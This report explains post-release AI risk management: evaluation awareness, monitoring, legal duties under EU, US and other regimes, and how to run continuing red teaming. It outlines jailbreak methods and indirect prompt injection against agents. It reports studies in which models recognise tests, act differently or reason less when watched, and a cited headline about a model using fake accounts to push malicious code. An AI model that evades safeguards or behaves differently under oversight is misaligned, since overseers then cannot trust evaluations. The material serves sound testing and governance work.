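# Overseeing AI after release: ongoing red teaming, coordinated testing and monitoring in risk-management guidance

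## Why testing before release is not enough

Besides training AI models to refuse dangerous requests, the companies that build them usually test them before release by measuring what they can do and trying to provoke harmful answers. Those tests are necessary, but each one covers a single version of a product under conditions the testers chose. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, evaluations before release often fail to predict behaviour in the real world. Risk-management guidance, some of it now legally binding, therefore asks companies to keep testing after release, let outsiders test, monitor their systems in use, and report and fix problems.

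### The basic terms

A pharmacy chain might have a chat assistant on its website, built by a software firm around a language model that an AI laboratory trained. The firm adds written instructions, a search tool for the product catalogue and a filter that blocks certain replies. The *model* is the trained network alone, while the *system* is the whole product, with its tools, filters, instructions and users. A system can be unsafe even when its model is safe, for instance if the search tool supplies the model with an outdated leaflet. A good filter can also make the system safer by blocking a bad answer from the model.

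A *provider* develops a model or system and puts it on the market. Here the laboratory provides the model and the software firm provides the assistant. The pharmacy chain, which uses the assistant in its own work, is the *deployer*. Each of them has only some of the relevant information. The laboratory knows how it trained the model, and the pharmacy chain sees what customers actually ask.

*Red teaming* means trying to make an AI system fail or cause harm, in order to find its weaknesses before others do. A tester at the software firm might pose as a tired parent and press the assistant to recommend an adult painkiller for a toddler.

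*Post-deployment monitoring* is any measurement of an AI system after it has gone into at least partial real use, such as a trial in two shops. For example, a pharmacist might read a sample of the system's conversations from the past week every Monday and count the unsafe answers. The definition follows *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). EU texts call the same activity post-market monitoring.

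### How test results go out of date

Language models normally choose each next word partly at random, so a customer who asks the pharmacy assistant the same question twice may get two different answers. One safe answer is therefore weak evidence of safety, and even a long series of tests can miss a rare failure. Suppose each conversation has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a dangerous answer. The chance that 1,000 test conversations contain no dangerous answer is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90%. A service that handles a million conversations a month would produce about a hundred dangerous answers in that time. One practitioner complained to Rao and colleagues that measuring and recording this kind of uncertainty is "underappreciated, in fact, ignored" in the field.

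Real users also differ from the ones testers imagine. Much testing relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with standard scoring, and many of these use multiple-choice questions that a model can get right by a shortcut. Customers write their own questions. They leave out their age, misspell the name of the medicine, or use a language that was rare in the training data, where safeguards sometimes fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses. The report gives no rate for these responses, so the study is evidence that they can occur despite good scores, but weaker evidence of how common they are.

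The product may also change after release. The software firm may replace the model with a newer one, or connect the assistant to the ordering system, where its mistakes can cause wrong deliveries. The deployer may not have asked for these changes, and participants in NIST's workshops described the strain of keeping up with rapid releases from their vendors. Even a change of tone can make a model less reliable. In another study from the same review, researchers gave language models extra training to make them sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models, so a company that reran only its benchmarks after such an update would have missed the problem.

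Finally, attackers keep learning new ways to get past a model's safeguards after it is released. A *jailbreak* is a way of wording or arranging a request so that a model ignores its safety rules. Researchers have got past safety training just by putting a harmful request into the past tense, or by splitting a forbidden task into harmless-looking steps. Defences have improved. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how long its red teamers needed to find a "universal" jailbreak, one that gets round a model's rules in general. The time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement, according to the UK government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. However, every system tested could still be bypassed in some way. The measure also covers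 only the time needed to discover a jailbreak. Someone who copies a published one needs almost none of that time, so a reassuring test result can stop being valid the day the method appears online.

### Models that recognise a test

A test is also only useful if the model behaves roughly as it would outside the test. Models can now often detect that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, calls this awareness "verbalized" when a model writes in its chain of thought, the working text it produces before answering, that it appears to be in a test environment.

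On 2 December 2026, AISI published its findings on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In 96% of runs of one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to an account of the findings by the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技 (2026), *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*. Google's Gemini 4 Argon went further, writing in its chain of thought that evaluators were reading it.

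Mythos 5.2 raised the possibility that it was being tested in 96% of runs, so the testers could not count on it taking their scenario at face value. Raising a possibility is weaker than believing it, so the figure does not show that the model was sure it was in a test. Nor does it show that the suspicion made the model behave better, since the 4% of runs without it offer little to compare against. The figure also covers a single test, and we don't know from it how often the model would raise the same question during ordinary work for customers. If it did so almost as often, the suspicion would do little to distinguish the test from real use, and good behaviour in the test would be better evidence than it first appears.

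Anthropic's measurement comes closer to capturing the effect on behaviour. In its audits, an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of the test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. Of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 43% scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for the company's Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the pseudonymous writer cheema (2026) objects that the company says almost nothing about the direction or size of the change. The objection is fair, because readers who know only that awareness was connected to a choice cannot tell how far to discount the safety results.

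*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) surveys earlier experiments on other models, which had mixed results. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that writing about being tested had little effect on how reasoning models with downloadable weights behaved on benchmarks. Aranguri and Bloom found that it made one such model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more often on a safety benchmark. Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about a test made models less likely to take covert actions. If they are right, some of the apparent benefit of training models not to scheme may come from models recognising the test.

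Searching the chain of thought for remarks about being tested is also not enough to establish whether a model behaves differently under test. Work by Deckenbach and colleagues, discussed in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), suggests that knowledge about evaluations picked up in training can make models act more safely even when they write nothing about being tested. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after it told them that a monitor was watching.

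These doubts already affect what evaluators are willing to conclude. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches its developers' intentions, because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether newer Claude models had behaved better than an earlier one because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. Monitoring models in real use supplies evidence that no laboratory scenario can, but it cannot remove the problem, since a model may suspect a test there too.

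### What NIST AI 800-4 offers

The report by Rao and colleagues, which NIST published in March 2026 as AI 800-4, is the fullest official account of why that evidence is hard to collect. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced models, produced it. The report gives three reasons for monitoring a system after release: to confirm that it works reliably and as expected in real conditions, to track unforeseen outputs, and to find unexpected consequences of using it in new or changing settings. At the pharmacy chain, monitoring for the third reason might reveal that staff have begun using the customers' assistant to check prescriptions, a job nobody tested it for.

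CAISI staff began with 23 papers and a draft list of topics. In April and May 2025 they held three online workshops: one for federal agencies, one for invited specialists from universities, civil society and industry, and a larger one with the NIST AI Consortium. About 200 outside experts took part, by the report's count, along with staff from more than ten federal agencies. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements by theme and did the same with passages from the literature, which had grown to 87 papers. This work produced a long list of obstacles and six monitoring categories, which range from whether a system still works as intended to its large-scale effects on people.

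AI 800-4 describes problems but gives no instructions. It does not specify how many conversations a company should sample, what failure rate should raise an alarm or how soon to report an incident. It lists who should monitor, and how often, as open questions. Participants said they lacked standards to work against and repeatedly asked for guidance.

The report's evidence also has limits. CAISI did not record the workshops, so the quotations come from notes. The literature search stopped in June 2025, well before the current generation of models. The number of comments on a topic reflects what participants chose to talk about, so it is a poor guide to how often the problem occurs. The report is most useful as a checklist of difficulties to plan for.

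### The working cycle

The guidance varies, but it shares a fairly simple routine of testing, letting others test, monitoring, reporting, acting and testing again. The steps need not come in strict order. A customer's complaint can start the cycle, and a new model version means starting again from the beginning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise treats risk management as a repeating process that runs through development and use. AISI already tests leading systems before and after deployment, and its findings help developers strengthen their safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

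In the pharmacy's case, the software firm might first ask its assistant about a dangerous combination of medicines and get the right warning. The firm then gives an outside toxicologist access on agreed terms, and she gets an unsafe answer by asking how doctors used to prescribe the two drugs together. The firm fixes this and releases the assistant. Some weeks later, the pharmacist finds two customers in her Monday sample who got the unsafe answer without using any trick, because they had written in Polish.

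The pharmacy chain reports the conversations to the software firm, which tells the laboratory in case the fault lies in the model. If a customer has been harmed, one or more of the three may also have to report it to a regulator. The firm switches off advice on combining medicines in every language except English while it works on a repair. Before switching the advice back on, the firm tests again with the original question, the toxicologist's version, and Polish versions of both. It also asks ordinary questions about cough syrup, because customers would go elsewhere for advice if the repair made the assistant refuse everything.

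## Working out which requirements apply

A law may require an organisation to test and monitor its AI, the organisation may have promised to do so, or a public body may only recommend it. These are easy to confuse because laws, codes and guidance use similar terms, but the consequences of not complying differ. A regulator can fine a company for breaking a law but not for ignoring a recommendation. A company chooses whether to publish a safety policy, but the policy can become binding if a customer writes it into a contract, and California now requires the largest developers to follow the policies they publish.

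### Five questions to ask about each product

A company can be a provider of one product and a deployer of another, so it should go through the questions separately for each.

Whether a company is a provider or a deployer depends more on whose name is on the product than on who wrote the code. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that commissions a system and puts it into service under its own name or trademark is a provider, even if it charges nothing. The pharmacy chain is a deployer while it uses the software firm's product, but it probably becomes a provider if it orders the same assistant under its own brand. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), any organisation with an own-brand chatbot must therefore make clear to customers that they are talking to an AI system. That duty has applied since 2 August 2026.

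The company then needs to know whether it provides a model, a system or both. A laboratory that sells access to its model through a programming interface provides a model. If it also runs a chat app, it provides a system too. A firm that builds on someone else's model usually provides only a system, unless it retrains the model heavily. The Commission's 2025 guidelines set the threshold for heavy retraining at a third of the computation used to train the original model.

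The third question is how capable the model is, and the law uses training computation as a rough measure of this. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California and New York set their threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. A common rule of thumb estimates a language model's training computation by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) by the number of word pieces in the training data, and then by six. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion word pieces would have taken about 2.4 × 10^25 operations. Its provider would have the EU's duties for systemic-risk models but not California's duties for frontier models. A provider can contest the EU presumption, and the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the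 threshold. Better training methods can produce a very capable model with less computation, so a fixed threshold can miss some capable models.

The requirements for a system depend more on its sector than on its computation. The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which can qualify through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses, or Annex I, a list of product-safety laws such as those on medical devices. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring, credit scoring and AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery as examples of high-risk uses. Most systems fall under neither annex. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Commission estimated when it prepared its proposal that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

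Finally, the company has to check where it sells or uses the product. According to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Act covers providers based anywhere if they place systems or models on the EU market. A company in San Francisco with customers in Rotterdam therefore has to comply with both EU and Californian law.

### The AI Act and the most advanced models

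Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a small number of companies. They must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including documented "adversarial testing", the Act's term for red teaming. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these providers.

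The article gives no interval for repeating the adversarial tests. The European Commission's *Recital 114* is a passage from the Act's preamble, which helps with interpretation but creates no duties of its own. Under the recital, providers should evaluate a model "in particular prior to" its first release, with internal or independent external testing "as appropriate". They should also assess and mitigate systemic risks continuously. A provider could hardly do that for years based on one round of tests, so the duty implies some repetition, but the amount is left open.

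These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply by 2 August 2027.

### The EU Code

Most large providers try to meet Article 55 through the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the "EU Code"). It is much more specific than the Act. Signatories agree to reassess a model's risks throughout its life, monitor it after release and, with some exceptions, use independent external evaluators. They also agree to report serious incidents and to justify their decisions to the AI Office in a Model Report.

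Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties behind it apply whether or not a provider signs. A provider that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Meta, for example, declined to sign in 2025, but Article 55 still applies to its models if they pose systemic risk.

A company that signs the Code has a recognised way to argue that it complies with the AI Act, but the AI Office can still disagree. Under the Act, a company that follows a *harmonised standard*, a European technical standard written at the Commission's request, gets a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators start by assuming that it complies with whatever the standard covers. The Commission presents the Code as a practical tool comparable to such standards, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, notes that the Code carries no such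 presumption. As of that month, the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

### The AI Act and high-risk systems

Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to set up and document a monitoring system proportionate to the technology and its risks. Providers must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse performance data, which may come from deployers, throughout a system's lifetime (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 72*), so waiting for complaints is not enough. They must use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements.

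The monitoring must follow a written plan, which forms part of the system's technical documentation. The Commission was originally going to impose a uniform template for the plan, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and removed that power. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Providers get more freedom to fit the plan to their product, but they have little official help in writing it until the guidance is published.

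Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies when a provider learns of a serious incident, whether through monitoring or from a customer. The provider must report the incident to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for products, in the country where it happened. It must also investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. If the same company or corporate group makes both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, the report generally goes to the AI Office instead.

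Neither article mentions red teaming. A provider might well need it to meet the Act's separate requirements on robustness and cybersecurity, but Article 72 is about collecting and analysing performance data.

### The disputed starting date

The 2026 amendments postponed the main rules for high-risk systems because the supporting standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. It is less clear whether the postponement extends to Articles 72 and 73.

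The difficulty arises because the amendment postponed three sections of Chapter III, which contain the definition of a high-risk system and most of the duties attached to it. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, where the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 still applies. Digital Policy Alert's database entry *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* therefore lists both articles as applicable since that day to systems under Section A of Annex I, which includes medical devices. The *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, instead give December 2027 and August 2028 as the dates for incident reporting and the related provider and deployer duties.

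The later dates are the better reading for practical purposes, mainly because of Article 111(2), which was also amended. It exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before Chapter III starts to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers the whole regulation except its prohibitions, so it should include monitoring and incident reports. So even if Articles 72 and 73 formally began to apply in August 2026, nearly every system they could reach today is exempt. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* also supports this reading. For August 2026 it lists enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models, prohibitions, transparency and AI literacy, and it lists the high-risk rules under the later dates.

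No court has settled the point, so a cautious provider could start monitoring now. It will need a working system by 2027 or 2028 anyway, and a year of data from real use would help it write a better plan.

The exemption for older systems applies to a type and model of system, so later copies of an unchanged design are also exempt. If the design changes significantly after the starting date, the exemption ends and the provider must meet all the high-risk requirements. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Commission's list of frequent questions still gives the cut-off for older systems as 2 August 2026, the date that applied before the amendment.

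One new duty applies whether or not a system is high-risk. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. According to the amending regulation's preamble, those safeguards include correcting misuse that the provider observes or that others report, so providers of image generators already have a legal reason to watch for abuse after release.

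### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting operations from later fine-tuning. It places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) defines as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

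A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how it uses outside parties to assess them. Before releasing a new frontier model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require outside testing or a schedule of red teaming, but if a developer promises monthly red teaming in its framework, stopping after two months could be a violation. This lets the state enforce published promises, though it also gives companies some reason to promise less.

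Older summaries of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, are misleading because the law has changed so much. The bill the legislature first passed covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computation. The final version adopts California's division between frontier and large frontier developers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, as the law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

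The two laws still differ in their deadlines for reporting a safety incident, which are 72 hours in New York and usually 15 days in California. New York's law also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, so a developer's duties may grow without a new statute. The state's Attorney General can enforce the law too, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

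A federal law could override both. New York's new office may accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

### US federal agencies

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, sets binding requirements for federal agencies' own use of AI, except in national security systems. It does not regulate private companies, although agencies can pass its requirements on to vendors through contracts.

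The strictest rules concern "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt minimum practices for it. They must test a system before deployment, write an impact assessment and have someone who did not develop the system review it, monitor performance and possible harm during use, and give affected people a way to appeal. The minimum practices do not include red teaming. An agency that cannot meet them must stop using the system, unless its chief AI officer grants a written waiver.

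### What NIST recommends

The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023, is probably the best-known voluntary text. It sorts the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Each function has a list of outcomes that an organisation should aim for. Under Measure 2.4, for example, a system's functionality and behaviour are "monitored when in production". Manage 4.1 adds plans for monitoring after deployment, including ways to collect user feedback, respond to incidents and shut a system down.

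The Generative AI Profile, a July 2024 companion to the framework, applies it to systems that produce text, images and other content, and suggests more than 200 actions. One, under Map 2.3, is to plan for systems to "undergo regular adversarial testing to identify vulnerabilities and potential manipulation or misuse". Others are to check regularly whether users can get round safety measures and whether security measures still work.

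NIST does not mandate continuous red teaming, though these passages are probably the origin of the common claim that it does. NIST does not regulate AI companies, and it describes the framework as voluntary. The Profile's actions are suggestions, and the Profile states that not all of them are relevant to every organisation. "Regular" is also weaker than "continuous", so a company that red-teamed its assistant every quarter would be following the suggestion.

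NIST only recommends regular adversarial testing, but a contract or another law may give that recommendation legal weight. If a hospital's contract requires a supplier to follow the Profile, the supplier would break the contract by ignoring it. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in effect since January 2026, gives companies a different incentive to follow the Profile. A company that finds its own violation can defend itself partly by showing that it substantially complied with the latest version.

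A contract that refers to either document should name the version. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. That instruction did not cover the parts on monitoring and adversarial testing, but a revision could still renumber or reword them.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and Singapore's framework for agents

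ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage AI, including how it assigns responsibility, assesses risks, audits itself and corrects failures. An organisation can hire an outside body to certify that it meets the standard. The controls include monitoring AI systems in operation and telling users about incidents, but an organisation can leave out a control if it justifies doing so.

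The auditor examines the organisation's management and need not attack the model, so the certificate does not prove that a product is safe, though buyers sometimes treat it as proof. A company could have excellent records of a weak testing programme. The certificate also does not bring the AI Act's presumption of conformity, because ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard under the Act. The first harmonised standard to be completed, on quality management for AI providers, was published in October 2026, after European standards bodies had missed two deadlines.

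Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It covers agents, AI systems that plan and use tools to take actions, such as changing a database or making a payment. The framework is voluntary. It advises organisations to limit what an agent can access before they deploy it, and to name the people responsible for it. It also recommends testing whole sequences of actions as well as final answers, releasing the agent gradually, and continuing to monitor and test it after release. Testing sequences is useful well beyond Singapore, because an agent that correctly tells a customer "your order is cancelled" may have cancelled three other orders too, and a test that checks only the final message would miss this.

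### The texts compared

The table shows what each text directly calls for. Where an entry is "no", a provider may still need the activity, such as red teaming, to meet a more general duty.

| Text | Who is covered | Force in December 2026 | Ongoing red teaming | Outside testing | Monitoring in use | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Binding | Adversarial testing required, no interval set | Not always required | Implied by the duty to assess risks | Yes |
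| AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Binding law; in practice from December 2027 or August 2028, though the date is disputed | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| EU Code | Providers that sign | Voluntary; helps show compliance with Article 55 | Yes, as part of repeated risk assessment | Yes, with exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Binding | Only if the developer's own framework promises it | Large developers must disclose their use of it | Only if the developer's own framework promises it | Yes |
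| New York RAISE Act | Broadly as in California | Binding from 1 January 2027 | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California | Yes |
| Memorandum M-25-21 | US federal agencies using high-impact AI | Binding on agencies | No | No, but an independent review | Yes | Not among the minimum practices |
| NIST framework and Generative AI Profile | Any organisation | Voluntary | Recommended | Recommended as one option | Recommended | Recommended |
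| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation that adopts it | Voluntary, with optional certification | No | Outside audit of management, if certified | Yes | Plan for informing users |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Organisations deploying agents | Voluntary | Repeated testing recommended | No | Recommended | No duty to report to an authority |

### A model provider and a hospital

Suppose a laboratory in San Francisco has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It has annual revenue of $3 billion, has signed the EU Code and sells access to the model in Europe. A private hospital in Rotterdam uses the model in two ways. Its doctors draft discharge letters with the laboratory's ready-made chat product. Its IT department has also connected the model to the emergency department's intake form, creating a hospital-branded tool that suggests how urgently each patient needs a doctor.

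Most of the laboratory's duties come from the model. The laboratory must comply with Article 55, and it has promised to do so in the way the EU Code describes. In California, it must publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents. New York's law will add its own duties in January. The NIST framework is voluntary unless the laboratory has promised a customer to follow it.

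The hospital has few AI Act duties for the discharge letters because it is a deployer and drafting letters is not on the Act's high-risk list. It must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, and laws on patient data and medical care apply as usual. Articles 72 and 73 don't require anyone to monitor the letters. It would still be sensible for a doctor to compare a sample with the patients' records each month, because a letter with the wrong dose can hurt someone.

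Annex III, by contrast, lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, and the hospital is both provider and deployer of the triage tool because it has put the tool into service under its own name. If the hospital first uses the tool in spring 2028, it needs a monitoring plan from the start and must report serious incidents, but if it starts in autumn 2027, Article 111(2) exempts it until the tool's design changes significantly. Replacing the underlying model in 2028 might be such a change, so an upgrade the laboratory regards as routine could require a lot of compliance work from the hospital.

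If the tool also counts as a medical device, most reports of harm to patients would go through medical-device law. Article 73 would then require reports only of breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, such as discrimination against a group of patients. According to the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 72*, a provider that already has a monitoring plan for a device can add the AI Act's elements to it, as long as the protection is equivalent.

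If the hospital had bought the tool from a specialist firm that sold it under its own name, the firm would be the provider. The hospital would still have duties under Article 26 once the high-risk rules apply. It would have to follow the instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the tool, keep its logs and monitor how it works. If it saw a serious risk, it would have to suspend use and alert the firm and the authorities.

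Suppose that in summer 2028 the hospital's own tool misreads a Dutch expression for chest pain, and a patient dies in the waiting room. If the tool is not a medical device, the hospital has to report the death to the Dutch authority under Article 73. It should also tell the laboratory, which must consider whether its model contributed and whether it must report to the AI Office. California would probably not receive a report, because a mistaken triage suggestion is not a "critical safety incident" under its law, which uses that term only for events such as harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model or theft of its weights.

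In the United States, the result would depend on who runs the hospital. If the Department of Veterans Affairs ran it, M-25-21 would apply and the triage tool would almost certainly be high-impact, so the hospital would have to test it before deployment and monitor it afterwards. If it were a private hospital in Ohio, no text in the table would impose duties on its use of the tool, although medical-device rules and malpractice law might. Its best chance of securing regular testing would be through the purchase contract, which could require the supplier to repeat its red teaming whenever the model changes and to report failures found at other hospitals.

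## Running red teaming as a continuing programme

A supplier that has agreed to repeat its red teaming still has to decide whom to imitate, what to attack, how to count a success and what to do with the results. The laws and guidance leave most of this open. A workable programme has eight steps:

1. Name the harms to look for and the attackers who might cause them.
2. Choose the target, which may be the model alone or the whole system.
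3. Divide the work between human experts and automated attackers.
4. Write down what counts as a successful attack before making the first attempt.
5. Attack, and log each finding with the name of the person who must deal with it.
6. Repair the weakness.
7. Confirm that the repair works and has not broken anything else.
8. Add the attack to a suite of tests, and rerun the suite after every change.

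### Harms and attackers

"Unsafe medical advice" is too vague a harm to test for, because two testers may disagree about whether they have found it. "The assistant recommends more than the maximum daily dose on the leaflet" is specific enough. The software firm might also test whether the pharmacy assistant reveals one customer's orders to another or cancels orders without the customer's consent.

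*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) describes seven kinds of attacker, who differ in what they can reach. The simplest has only the chat box. Another sends thousands of requests and adjusts each one to the last reply. A third never talks to the assistant but controls a web page, email or document that the assistant will read. Others tamper with the training data, with later fine-tuning or with software the product depends on, and an insider may have access to logs and settings. Each kind calls for a different test and defence. For example, a limit on requests per hour slows down an attacker who sends thousands of them but does nothing about a leaflet in the product catalogue that an attacker has altered.

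In an *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI system reads while it works, rather than typing them into the chat as in a direct injection. Indirect injection is a particular problem for agents, because they may act on what they read.

A red team should also imitate people who mean no harm, such as the customers who asked in Polish about medicines. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) note in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* that most testing is still in English.

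### The model or the whole system

Natanzi and Tang point out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot but dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. Attacking the model alone takes less effort, and the results are useful for every product built on it. An attack on the pharmacy's whole system takes longer to set up, but only that test covers the search tool, the filter and the connection to the ordering system.

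Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that AI companies focus too much on finding flaws in models they have already built. They trace red teaming from Prussian war games through Cold War simulations to computer security, and in their account a red team's original job was to question a plan and its assumptions. They propose red teaming at two levels, the model and the whole system. Model-level red teaming is the familiar attack on the model. System-level red teaming covers seven stages, from the first idea to retirement, and starts by asking whether the problem needs AI at all and what the system must never do.

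A tester who spent an afternoon behind the pharmacy's counter would probably discover that staff use the customers' assistant to check prescriptions, which a red team could miss even after trying ten thousand jailbreaks on the model.

Testing has become broader because testers now often attack agents that are carrying out tasks. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, built an automated attacker that follows an agent through a whole task in simulated settings such as banking and workplace chat. It measures how far the agent gets along the path the attacker wants, and uses that to improve the next attempt. This captures attacks that nearly worked, which a test that recorded only the final outcome would miss. In the workplace-chat setting, the attacker succeeded in 77.1% of cases, compared with 58.3% for the best existing automated method.

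The other reply is that many products share a flaw because they use the same model. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition and found one attack template that worked, with small changes, in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. Finding such a flaw once in the model takes much less work than finding it again in every product. But Dziemian and colleagues conclude from this result that products need defences outside the model.

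These replies answer only part of the objection. An agent test still starts with an outsider trying to make the agent misbehave, and it won't reveal that a tired pharmacist has stopped checking the answers. The objection is weaker against a laboratory, which cannot see most of the products built on its model, than against the firms that build and use those products. The software firm should therefore attack its own complete system even if the laboratory has tested the model thoroughly, and should ask pharmacists how they use the system.

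### What counts as a success

Testers should decide what counts as a success before they see the replies, because deciding afterwards can unintentionally skew the result. The rule they choose can also change the result a great deal. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, most scenarios used two judges. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored whether the agent's final reply hid this from the user. About 16% of attempts against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the first check, but only about half of those also passed the second, so the published attack success rate was 8.5%. The lower figure counts only hidden attacks, but a customer whose order has disappeared is harmed even if the assistant discloses it.

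Automatic judges also make mistakes. *CT0* (2026), the technical report on the cybersecurity model CT0, describes tests using attacks from the same competition. One checker recorded a success even after testers had replaced the malicious text with neutral text, so a recorded success does not prove that the attack caused the action. Testers can check for this with a control run, which repeats the scenario without the attack.

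An automatic judge's small error rate matters most when real successes are rare. If 50 of 10,000 attempts succeed and the judge wrongly marks 1% of the failures as successes, it will add about 100 false successes, and two thirds of the reported total will be wrong. A person should therefore read every reported success and a sample of the failures. The AI company Reflection describes a similar check in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Three people labelled each of 600 replies as a refusal, an answer and so on, and the automatic judge agreed with the majority 91.5% of the time. That is fairly good, but it would be too low to reliably support claims about a failure rate of 1%.

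A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent is incompetent. Reflection found that one competing model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, completed only 21.7% of ordinary tasks in one test when nobody was attacking it, so it cannot carry out many malicious instructions either. Testers should therefore report how well the system does its normal work alongside how often attacks succeed.

### Human experts and automated attackers

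Human experts are the best judges of what is dangerous in their field. The toxicologist who tested the pharmacy assistant knew which combination of medicines to ask about, and would have recognised an answer that sounded careful but was wrong. People also notice problems nobody listed in advance. But human testing is slow and expensive, and two people may test the same thing quite differently. Majumdar and colleagues add that the work can harm testers psychologically, because they spend their days with disturbing material.

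Srivastava and colleagues' main argument for automated attackers is that they can try thousands of variations and repeat them after every update. The simplest replay a fixed list of attacks, while more capable ones adapt as a human attacker would.

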